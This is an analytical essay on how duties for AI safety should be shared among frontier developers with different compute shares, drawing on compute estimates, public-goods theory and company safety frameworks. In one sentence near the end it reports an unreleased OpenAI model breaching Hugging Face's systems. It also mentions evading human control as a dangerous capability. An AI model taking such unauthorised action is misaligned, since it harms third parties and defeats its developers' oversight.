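# How responsibility for AI safety is divided among developers with unequal shares of compute

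## The question and the argument from a small share

Only a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train frontier AI models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI systems. These frontier developers have very different amounts of the computing power needed for training. Some of the harms that researchers fear most, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, would hurt people everywhere, whichever company had trained the model. It is not obvious how much of the work of preventing these harms each company should do. A developer with a small share of the computing power can argue that the larger companies cause most of the risk, so they owe most of the safety work and should begin it. Parts of this small-share argument are reasonable, but it combines several claims that can be true or false separately.

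### Compute as a yardstick

In this field, computing power is usually called compute. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that compute matters because it lets developers train larger models on more data, and such models do better at a wide range of tasks. Training compute for the models that use the most of it has grown about fivefold a year. The largest training runs have probably used more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that chips carry out.

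Lawmakers like compute for more practical reasons. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists three: there are fairly authoritative ways to measure it, a developer can estimate it before the model exists, and outsiders such as data centre operators may be able to verify it. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) adds that the chips are made by a concentrated industry, which makes them easier to track. Several laws therefore use a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which extra duties apply. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), 10²⁶ FLOP has become a standard threshold.

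Compute is used in this debate both as a sign of what a developer can build and as a measure of its responsibility, but the second use is less reliable. Training compute predicts risk poorly on its own, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* acknowledges, because it leaves out how people distribute and use a model. Developers can also make a trained model more capable by letting it compute for longer during inference, the stage when it produces answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing threshold rules and finds none that attaches a duty to inference. Another way to gain capability is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples, so a company with little compute can gain some of the capability that a rival spent heavily to develop.

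A threshold applies to the compute used to train one model, whereas a company's share is its part of some total, such as all the chips that frontier developers own. A company with few chips can therefore cross the same threshold as a company ten times its size by putting most of its chips into a single large training run.

### Blame, precaution and payment

A developer can be responsible in at least three senses. It can be to blame for a past harm, which means that it caused the harm and, usually, that it was at fault. It can have a duty of precaution, which requires it to act now by testing a model before release, protecting it from theft, and delaying release if the tests go badly. It can also have a duty to contribute money or compute, for example to fund safety research or compensate victims, even if it has done nothing wrong.

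A developer's share of compute can matter for one kind of responsibility but not for another. Suppose developers A, B, C and D hold 50, 30, 15 and 5 percent of their combined frontier compute. If D neglects its security, and criminals steal its model and do great damage with it, D is the one to blame among the four, regardless of its share. If instead nothing has gone wrong and the four set up a common fund for safety research, most people would probably find it fair for A to contribute ten times as much as D. It is much less clear how a developer's share affects the precautions it should take, and most of the dispute is about precautions.

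### The premises

In D's mouth, the small-share argument has four premises:

1. Risk follows compute, so a developer with 5 percent of the compute creates about 5 percent of the danger.
2. Responsibility follows contribution to the risk.
3. My share of the compute is small.
4. The others will carry on whatever I do.

People draw two conclusions from these premises, often together. The first, that a developer with a small share owes little, needs only the premises about risk, responsibility and share. The second, that the larger developers must move first, depends on the claim that the others will carry on. It also concedes more than the first, because D could accept a heavy duty and still postpone it until A and B have acted. The two conclusions are hard to reconcile, because if D owes 5 percent of the effort, it owes that now, whether or not A has contributed its half.

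The claim that others will carry on also has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, A, B and C behave as before, so if D stops, its own part of the danger disappears. On the strong reading, known as replaceability, they take over D's customers, staff and chips and do what D would have done. If this holds in full, D's marginal risk (the danger its model adds to what would exist without it) is zero and its restraint achieves nothing. D needs the strong reading to show that stopping would be pointless, but the evidence people offer often supports only the weak one.

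The premise isn't special to D either. D can point to the 95 percent of compute that others hold, but C can point to 85 percent, B to 70 and even A to 50. They do all face a real pressure. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, describe careful development as a collective action problem, because many companies would prefer lower risk all round, but a company that takes care alone spends extra money and time and may lose its lead. They grant that being first may be worth less than companies suppose, which would weaken the pressure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise holds that coalitions usually address AI risks better than single companies or countries. That is a good reason for D to help build a coalition, but it doesn't settle what D owes while no coalition exists.

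The argument from capacity is a separate reason to ask more of the large developers. It holds that they should do more because they have more resources, regardless of who causes the risk. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* uses this argument to defend compute thresholds, since an organisation with more resources is likely to be able to bear more scrutiny. Climate diplomacy has a related principle, "common but differentiated responsibilities", which *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) traces to developing countries' fears that limits on emissions would hold back their growth. On this view, A would have more responsibility than D even if A's models were the safest of the four.

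However, D can rely less on the argument from capacity than it might hope. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of compute for a current frontier training run at about $500 million. A company that can spend that much is poor only in comparison with A, and can presumably pay to test the models it trains.

### How separate efforts combine

Whether a small contribution matters depends on how the contributions add up, and they need not literally add. Safety from an AI catastrophe is what economists call a public good: nobody can be shut out of it, and one person's enjoyment of it leaves no less for the rest. Economists used to assume that the amount of such a good is the sum of what everyone provides. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, set two other rules beside that one. If *x* stands for each developer's effort, the three are:

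- sum of efforts: safety = *x*(A) + *x*(B) + *x*(C) + *x*(D)
- weakest link: safety = the smallest of the four
- best shot: safety = the largest of the four

Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, uses a city under attack to illustrate three ways individual efforts can combine. The strength of the city's wall may depend on the total labour of the builders. It may instead depend only on the height of the wall's lowest point, where the enemy comes over. Or the city may have several walls, in which case only the highest one matters.

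Blomquist and colleagues give the joint development of standards for safety assessment as an AI example of **sum of efforts**. If the four developers contribute tests to a common set in proportion to their compute, and D drops out, 95 of every 100 tests remain. Here D's small share does excuse it from contributing as much as a larger developer, since nobody should expect D to supply half the tests.

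D's small share may not excuse much. Suppose, using invented figures, that the four developers together create a 1 percent chance each year of a disaster that kills a million people, and that each developer's part of the risk is proportional to its compute. D's part is then a 0.05 percent chance, or 500 expected deaths a year, which is still a large number even though A's part is 5,000. Suppose too that a precaution halves a developer's risk and costs an amount proportional to the developer's size. D pays a tenth of what A pays and prevents a tenth as many deaths, so each life saved costs the same at both companies, and if the precaution is worth taking at A, it is worth taking at D. D gets less for its money only when a precaution has a fixed cost, such as a set of tests that costs the same for any developer, and even then the cost seems to be more a reason to share the tests than to skip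 them.

The efficient division of work under this rule isn't based on size. In Varian's model, the party that can reduce the danger at the lowest cost should do all the work, and the law should make that party liable for failure. One party does everything because Varian assumes that each unit of effort costs a party the same as the last, but it seems right that parties with lower costs should do more. The model also gives a reason to doubt the demand that larger companies go first. Total effort is never higher when one party acts first and the other observes it than when both act at once, and it can be lower, because the first party may do nothing and leave the work to the other unless it cares much more about the outcome. Varian had computer systems in mind and left out commercial rivalry, so this result is more a warning about asking others to go first than a forecast.

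A developer with a small share of compute can account for nearly all of the risk if its safeguards are the weakest. Say all four developers have models able to help with a biological weapon. A, B and C block 99 percent of dangerous requests, while D, with 5 percent of the compute, blocks 60 percent. The average weighted by compute is about 97 percent, but a person who wants the weapon will go to D and get through four times in ten. This assumes that D's model is good enough to be useful, which is easier to achieve with distillation. One developer's carelessness can also harm the others commercially. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that it could devastate the entire industry by destroying public trust, while the careless company leaves most of the cost to its competitors.

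Hirshleifer found this rule somewhat reassuring, because each party knows that its own slackness lowers the result for everyone and so holds back less than it would if contributions were summed. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the theory in experiments where subjects moved in turn, and the results strongly supported it. But in Varian's version, the party that gains least relative to the effort required sets the level for everyone. When the effort required differs between parties, each new party may turn out to be the weakest, so a fifth developer with 1 percent of the compute could lower safety for all.

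D can fairly argue that if C leaves its own model unprotected, anything D does beyond C's level adds no safety until C improves. That would excuse D from doing more than C, but not for being the weak link. The legal rule that Varian recommends for such cases reflects this. A court sets one level of due care for everyone, and whoever falls below it pays when the system fails.

Some safety problems, called best-shot problems, need solving only once. If developer B finds a solution, A, C and D can use it. Blomquist and colleagues mention advances in formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a system behaves as specified. The research group AI Impacts (2016) puts the technical problem of controlling a very capable AI in the same class, along with defending the Earth from asteroids.

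D may well be right to leave this research to others, but the reason would be that they are better placed to succeed. D's small share of compute is only a rough sign of that. Experiments on the largest models need a great many chips, but work with proofs may need few, and D could employ the one team with the right idea. Hirshleifer also expected the worst shortfall under this rule, since each party is tempted to wait for another to succeed. And a solution protects nobody from a developer that ignores it, so once the method exists, its adoption is a weakest-link problem and D again has the same duty as A.

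Slowing down doesn't fit neatly under any of the three rules. AI Impacts, applying a scheme from the economist Scott Barrett to governments, includes a further class, "mutual restraint", for goods that exist because parties refrain from something, such as using nuclear weapons. The claim that others will carry on is strongest against this kind of restraint. It is much weaker against testing a model or keeping it secure, which D can do whether or not anyone follows.

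### What the experts were asked to rate

The largest survey of expert opinion on who is responsible for AI risks gives little support to the small-share argument but does not refute it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study that recruited 272 experts from 37 countries. Over three rounds in late 2025, they rated how responsible each of seven kinds of actor is for addressing each of 24 risks, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily), and could revise their ratings after seeing one another's anonymous answers. Developers of general-purpose AI had median ratings of 4 to 5 for nearly all the risks, and governments, regulators and standards bodies had the same for most of them. Members of the public affected by AI mostly had median ratings of 2 to 3.

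But "general-purpose AI developer" was a single category. A and D would both fall under it, so the experts could not rate one higher than the other. The study therefore supports the view that developers as a group bear a great deal of responsibility, but it provides no evidence about how they should divide it.

The ratings also don't show why developers scored so high. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility by an actor's obligation to lead, its capability to address the risk and its causal influence on the harm, but asked for a single overall rating. An expert thinking of causal influence might divide the burden by contribution to the risk, as in the small-share argument. One thinking of capability would consider resources and skill, and D could score well on skill. Saeri and colleagues regard disagreement about responsibility as largely normative, so more data would not settle it. They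 warn of an "accountability sink", in which responsibility shared among many actors ends up with none of them. Blomquist and colleagues similarly worry that calling safety a global public good could dilute the accountability of the leading developers, who have the most power to act.

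## Who holds the compute, and whether risk follows it

The imaginary developers A to D had exact shares of an agreed total. Most real developers don't publish how much compute they have, so outsiders must estimate it. There are also several totals to compare it with, and the same company can look small or very large depending on which one is used.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, publishes the most detailed public estimates of who owns AI compute. It measures stocks of chips in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's top speed on 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100 processor. On this measure, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google had the most, about a quarter of the total or the equivalent of 5 million H100s,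 according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). All Chinese companies together had just over 5 percent.

Nobody has counted the chips directly, so Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's statement that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. It divides that half among them using analysts' estimates, then adjusts the result to fit each company's capital spending. The Chinese figure is probably the least reliable, because it leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes both and estimates about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, compared with the roughly 1 million implied by Epoch's percentage, though ChinaTalk considers its estimate accurate only to within an order of magnitude. More recent Epoch data, reported in *Chart of the Week* by the investment newsletter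 Banyan Hill, sort new chips by country instead of by owner. The United States received about 72 percent of the new supply in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China has received less than 10 percent of everything supplied since 2022.

OpenAI and Anthropic barely appear in the ownership figures, because they rent almost all their chips. OpenAI's come mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic's mainly from Amazon and Google. If responsibility followed ownership, two of the most capable developers in the world would have almost none. Renting also lets a developer argue that responsibility lies with its cloud supplier as well as with its rivals.

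Renting chips rather than owning them is a weak excuse for a developer to neglect precautions. Microsoft could refuse to rent chips to OpenAI, and it is well placed to notice a very large training run, so it has some responsibility. But OpenAI decides how to test its models, when to release them and which safeguards to build in, so the supplier's responsibility doesn't seem to reduce the developer's. The case is less clear where a cloud company sells access to a developer's model and runs it on chips that the developer doesn't control. Microsoft does this with OpenAI's models, and watching for misuse there is at least partly its job. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the compute Microsoft uses this way at up to about a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet.

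Some developers rent chips from their rivals. Google rents chips to Anthropic, and in May 2026 SpaceX, which owns the developer SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), agreed to rent Anthropic an entire data centre and part of another for $1.25 billion a month. SpaceX also agreed to rent Google 110,000 processors from October. These deals are some evidence for replaceability, the claim that rivals will do whatever a restrained developer would have done. If D gives up its chips, A may be using them a few months later. But D could slow its training and keep the chips for testing its models, so that its rivals would gain none of them.

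### How much each developer uses

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) gives end-of-2025 estimates of the compute for research, training and inference at the five developers Epoch regards as the frontier of AI compute. The shares below are calculated from Epoch's middle estimates and a world total of 16 million H100-equivalents in operation.

| Developer | Compute used, in millions of H100-equivalents (90% range) | Share of world total | Share of the five |
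|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | 11% | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | 10% | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | 7% | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | 6% | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | 4% | 10% |

The ranges are wide because the evidence differs so much from company to company. Of the five, only OpenAI has disclosed its capacity over time as electrical power, which was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted this into a number of chips using the mix of processors Nvidia was selling, and got nearly the same number from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion. It describes its assumption about Meta as "vibe-sy". For Google DeepMind, it had to guess what share of Google's chips the lab uses, and settled on 46 percent, with a range from about a third to two thirds.

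The main source for Anthropic's compute is a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of OpenAI's. Anthropic's reported cloud bill was about 42 percent of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips or a late burst of growth could explain the difference, and Epoch allows for extra error because OpenAI may be biased. This shows a practical weakness in dividing safety duties by share of compute. A developer would want to look large to investors and small to whoever assigns the duties, and outsiders could not easily tell which figure was right.

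### One company under several totals

Even OpenAI, probably the largest user of the five, can claim a small share by measuring its use against the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) explains that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, but that some of those chips had not yet been installed. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were in operation, and OpenAI used 11 percent of them. If it takes six months, the total falls to 12 million and OpenAI's share rises to 15 percent.

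The same assumption affects Epoch's claim in May that the five developers together probably use less than half of the world's compute. Epoch's September estimates for the five add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, which is 38 percent of the world total if that total is 16 million, but 51 percent if it is 12 million. Less than half is still the better guess, but not by much.

If the total is the compute that the five developers use, OpenAI's share is 28 percent.

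Training compute alone is harder to estimate, because Epoch has only partial figures for research and training without inference. OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training in 2025, or some 900,000 H100-equivalents. DeepMind may have used around 1 million, but the evidence is weak. Anthropic spent most of its compute budget on research and training, which suggests at least 600,000. Nobody has published a figure for Meta or SpaceXAI, so each could have used anywhere from none to all of its compute for these purposes. On these numbers, OpenAI's share of the five developers' research and training compute is between 19 and 36 percent. These figures still cover more than training itself, since most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and not to final training runs.

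OpenAI can therefore describe its share of compute as a tenth, more than a quarter, or possibly over a third, or as close to zero if only ownership counts. The other developers can also choose how to describe their shares. SpaceXAI has 4 percent of the world total and 10 percent of the five developers' compute. DeepMind has 10 percent of the world total, or 25 percent if one counts everything its parent company owns.

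The world total seems the wrong total to use for most of the dangers at issue, because it includes the chips that choose advertisements and posts for Meta's users, and others that generate images or run small models, and few people expect a catastrophe from those. Counting them makes every frontier developer's share look smaller but doesn't reduce the risk from its models. A total limited to research and training is more relevant to who will first build a model with a dangerous ability, and inference compute is more relevant to how many people can use it. The parent company's whole fleet is a fair measure of who can afford safety research, and by that measure Google and Meta have much less reason to say they lack the money.

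If the total includes only the five developers' own compute, each has a larger share than D's 5 percent. Their absolute amounts are also large. Epoch AI estimates that a developer with 1 million H100-equivalents could do dozens of training runs at once on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. SpaceXAI had more than 600,000 H100-equivalents. With so few contributors, a policy change at any one of them affects a noticeable part of the whole.

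A developer's share of compute also depends on how compute is measured. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, a Russian news report of November 2026 on newer Epoch data, reports that the world's stock of AI chips grew 2.6-fold by peak speed in the year to mid-2026, but 4.6-fold by capacity to run AI agents, which also depends on memory and the connections between chips. Nvidia's Blackwell chips made up half of the stock by peak speed and about 73 percent by agent capacity. A developer that rents mostly Blackwell chips therefore has a larger share by agent capacity than by peak speed, with the same hardware.

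Shares of compute won't stay where they were in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's operating compute at the end of that year. Epoch AI calculates that if they started from 20 percent and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's stock tripled, their combined share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80 percent within five. Epoch presents this as an illustration and doubts that chip production could keep up. Still, a developer that calls itself small relative to the world total is making a comparison that would no longer hold if it expanded as planned.

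### Developers with less compute are only months behind

The choice of total would matter less if risk didn't follow compute. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are a useful test of this because the best of them come from Chinese companies with far fewer chips than the leading American companies.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model first matched each leading open-weight model's score on a performance index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had a score of 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. According to Epoch figures given in an article on longform.social, Amazon owns the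 equivalent of roughly 2.5 million H100s, more than all Chinese companies combined. Amazon rents many of those chips to others, so this isn't a fair comparison between Ergo and Kimi, but chip ownership was a poor guide to which company would have the better model.

The order at the top didn't follow compute either. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score on Raschka's list, 368, although Anthropic was third in compute a year earlier. Anthropic has since rented much more, so its compute rank may have changed.

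The gap is wider in cybersecurity, one of the fields where a capable model could do serious harm. In October 2026, Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry compared models on a cybersecurity version of Epoch's capability index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The top open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160. Mantell and Stewart (2026) point out in *The Epoch Brief* that this is between the scores of two OpenAI models from March and April, while the best closed models had reached 171. They add that some scores come from only a few tests. Britain's AI Security Institute had found a somewhat smaller gap in July. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent open models matched closed ones from four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

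These lags may be underestimates. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Developers can also tune a model to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison, found a gap of eight to ten months on tests with unpublished questions but only four to six on public ones. Still, even a ten-month lag is shorter than one would expect if a developer with a tenth of the compute created a tenth of the danger.

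### How capability spreads

Part of the explanation is that training gets cheaper. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe a model's performance *p* as the result of two conversions:

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Here *i* is the money a developer invests in training compute. Hardware converts the money into a number of operations (*f*ₕ), and algorithms convert the operations into performance (*f*ₐ). Both conversions improve with time. An image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 cost $5 in 2021. As a result, more of the smaller developers can afford a given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. The same improvements also have a performance effect, because a developer with a fixed budget gets a better model than before. This includes the leaders, so they keep moving ahead while the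 others catch up to the leaders' earlier performance.

These improvements alone may be too slow to explain a lag of a few months. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the price performance of AI chips doubles about every two years and that the compute needed to reach a given level of language model performance halves every 10 to 25 months. Together, these trends would halve the cost of reaching a given level every 7 to 12 months. D, with a tenth of A's compute, would then need two to three and a half years to match A's current model. Either efficiency has improved faster since 2023 or smaller developers have other ways of catching up, and probably both are true.

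Developers with less compute can also build on published methods. Once the leaders have shown that an approach works, a competent team can repeat it without running all the failed experiments. Nathan Lambert, in the newsletter Interconnects, sees Moonshot's Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, largely as the product of such work. Lambert thinks Moonshot scaled up known methods well, with far fewer resources than OpenAI or Anthropic.

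Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, also helps developers with less compute catch up, but analysts disagree about how much. Lambert thinks that distilling American models played a small part in Kimi K3 at most. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks it clearly contributed but is far from the whole explanation, and puts the model about six months behind. The think tank Institute for Progress gives distillation more weight. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports the institute's estimate that an American advantage of about 16 to 1 in training compute would by itself mean a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation removes roughly half of that lead.

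If each doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time, the Institute's estimate implies that D would be about 11 months behind A without distillation and between five and six months behind with it. Applying an estimate about two countries to two companies is a stretch, but it suggests that a tenfold difference in compute may translate only weakly into a difference in capability. Compute also seems to bring diminishing returns in research. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, suggests that a leading American developer with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart might do research about 1.9 times as fast. Parrack also warns that a rival could erase much of a lead overnight by stealing a model's parameters or training secrets.

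### Safeguards, reach and the lead

Capability isn't the same as risk, so a weaker model isn't necessarily safer, though D could reply that it is. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes the nonprofit SaferAI's test of GLM-5.2, Z.ai's earlier model. It was only a few months behind leading American models on cybersecurity and biology tasks, and it refused none of the offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks it was given. Even when a model does refuse such tasks, people who download it can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take the model back.

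Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how, in October, researchers used Z.ai's GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. They succeeded for six releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Such attacks don't require the best model, so Z.ai can supply a good enough one without a large share of compute.

A developer's own compute is also a poor guide to how widely people use its open-weight model, because they run it on other companies' chips. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that in August 2026 eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, were open-weight, and seven of those were Chinese. But the largest models need a lot of hardware, which limits who can run them. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, lists 64 or more AI processors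 for serving Kimi K3. The premise that risk follows compute holds better for closed models. A company that runs its own model can serve only as many users as its chips allow, so harms that grow with ordinary use should grow roughly with inference compute.

The best reason to keep some link between compute and responsibility is that the developers who invest most in compute will most likely be the first to encounter each dangerous ability. Pilz and colleagues argue this because abilities such as helping to design a biological weapon or evading human control need high performance. If the worst dangers come only from the most advanced models, D won't create them until later, when others may have prepared. Pilz and colleagues conclude that governments should require the largest compute investors to give warning of what they find, and that these companies should help build defences before the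 abilities spread.

That gives A a heavier duty to look for new dangers and report them, but it doesn't lighten D's duty to guard against dangers A has already found. If D releases an equally capable model six months later with weaker safeguards, harm is more likely to come from D's model, even though A reached that capability first. D can also read A's warnings and test results before it releases anything, so it has less excuse than A for being surprised by what its own model can do.

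## Company safety policies that depend on what rivals do

Since 2023, several developers have published safety frameworks, voluntary documents that describe how they will test and protect their most advanced models. These set out some of what the developers think they should do while rivals continue their own work. Most frameworks use if-then rules: if a model gains a certain dangerous ability, the company adds a certain safeguard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends that companies also commit to pausing development or deployment if they can't make the safeguard work. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some commitments go as far as deleting a model, while others only pause its development. Several companies have also included clauses that let them do less if a rival does less.

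### Anthropic's policy before 2026

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) gave the company little room to relax its safeguards because of what rivals did. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to meet its own safety requirements. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter protections at each higher level, according to how much danger a model added to a baseline. The baseline could change, so a model might move down a level if, for example, dangerous information became easier to find elsewhere. But Anthropic would not count other companies' language models as such a change, to avoid a "race to the bottom". It added that a catastrophic risk from rivals' models would not make such a risk from its own models acceptable.

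By version 2.2, of May 2025, a footnote said Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. The reason given was that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI, including from its own systems, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

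Under the same version, Anthropic judged whether a model could help amateurs make a biological weapon by comparing it with the online resources of 2023. Later releases by rivals therefore could not make a new model look harmless, but rivals could still affect what Anthropic did about a model it called dangerous.

### What version 3 changed

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3, giving three reasons (Anthropic, 2026). The first was that tests had not given clear answers. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't good enough to show that the risk was high. The second was that governments had moved slowly on safety while turning their attention to competitiveness. The third was that one company might be unable to meet the higher safety levels alone. RAND, a research organisation,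 had described its strictest standard for protecting models from theft as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

The third reason is a good reason not to promise the safeguard, but not yet a reason to train the model without it. A company that can't protect a model can still decline to build it, as Anthropic had promised to do in 2023. The case against pausing needs another premise. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026), in force since 8 July, argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says that this situation has not yet arisen but is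 likely enough to prepare for. The argument assumes that others will carry on and that Anthropic does good by staying near the front, and both claims are at issue in the dispute over one company stopping alone.

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's commitment to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. It instead lists the safeguards that Anthropic plans to have whatever its rivals do and, separately, recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone.

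The gap between Anthropic's promises and the industry recommendations depends on the danger. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections, which include classifiers that block dangerous requests. It expects these protections to meet the industry recommendation too. For models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons, it promises to extend protections of at least the same strength to more uses, and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats early. Under the more demanding industry recommendation, a developer should make a strong argument that even well-funded teams would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model.

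The difference between what Anthropic promises to do and what it recommends for developers generally is largest for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic promises ambitious security research, central records of its AI development, systematic tests of how its models behave, and public reports with at least one outside reviewer. It recommends that a developer be able to withstand the most capable states and its own staff, including the chief executive. Some of these promises are also goals in its safety roadmap, which Anthropic describes as public goals against which it will grade itself, not as hard commitments. The more dangerous the model, the more of the necessary protection depends on other companies or governments acting too.

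The policy mentions developer size only briefly. Anthropic would like outside bodies to decide which developers must submit safety analyses, and to spare smaller developers unnecessary compliance work. That is a reason to give D less paperwork, but not to let D release a dangerous model with weaker protection.

### When Anthropic would still delay

Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations, both involving what it calls highly capable models. These are models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that arrive as the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because AI is doing the research.

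If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and deployment. The delay will last until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay if it needs time to do so. If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay.

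Anthropic's commitments don't cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. The small-share argument is about this case, which seems the most likely one. If A, B and C all had Anthropic's policy and D had none, D's carelessness alone would release the other three from the duty to match one another's protection. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases its commitments don't cover. In notes on an April revision, Anthropic (2026) also stressed that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but that freedom doesn't oblige it to pause.

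The commitment that applies to a company in the lead somewhat supports the view that others should move first. However, "lead" here refers to capability, and Anthropic's recent models have scored above those of companies with more compute. A developer with a modest share of compute could therefore be the one that has to wait. This may seldom happen in practice, because even open-weight models are only months behind, so few companies could have clear evidence that nobody else would catch up soon.

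### OpenAI's conditions

OpenAI allows itself to relax safeguards too, but under tighter conditions. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development as well. If a rival develops or releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI reasons, the world becomes more dangerous and OpenAI's own safeguards can do less about it. It may then lower its requirements for that kind of capability, but only if it

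1. rigorously confirms that the rival has done this;
2. judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
3. publicly acknowledges the change; and
4. keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. It is still better than Anthropic's old footnote, which would have let Anthropic act on a forecast that a rival was about to pass a threshold. OpenAI has to wait until the rival has acted. The fourth condition also prevents a company following the clause from becoming the least careful developer. But if D blocked only 60 percent of dangerous requests, A could in principle go from blocking 99 percent to 61 percent, and only the second condition could prevent it. OpenAI puts no number on "meaningfully" and makes the judgement itself.

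Under the framework, rivals' conduct could also affect an ordinary release decision without OpenAI formally lowering a requirement. When OpenAI's internal safety group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' deployments. This need not lead to weaker safeguards, since the group could equally respond to a high baseline risk by being more careful.

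Version 2 still seems to be in force in December 2026, but OpenAI is replacing it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way, after an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated the company's Astra model Critical for cybersecurity under the existing framework. In 2025 the company had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which deals with risks as American and European laws define them, is a separate document.

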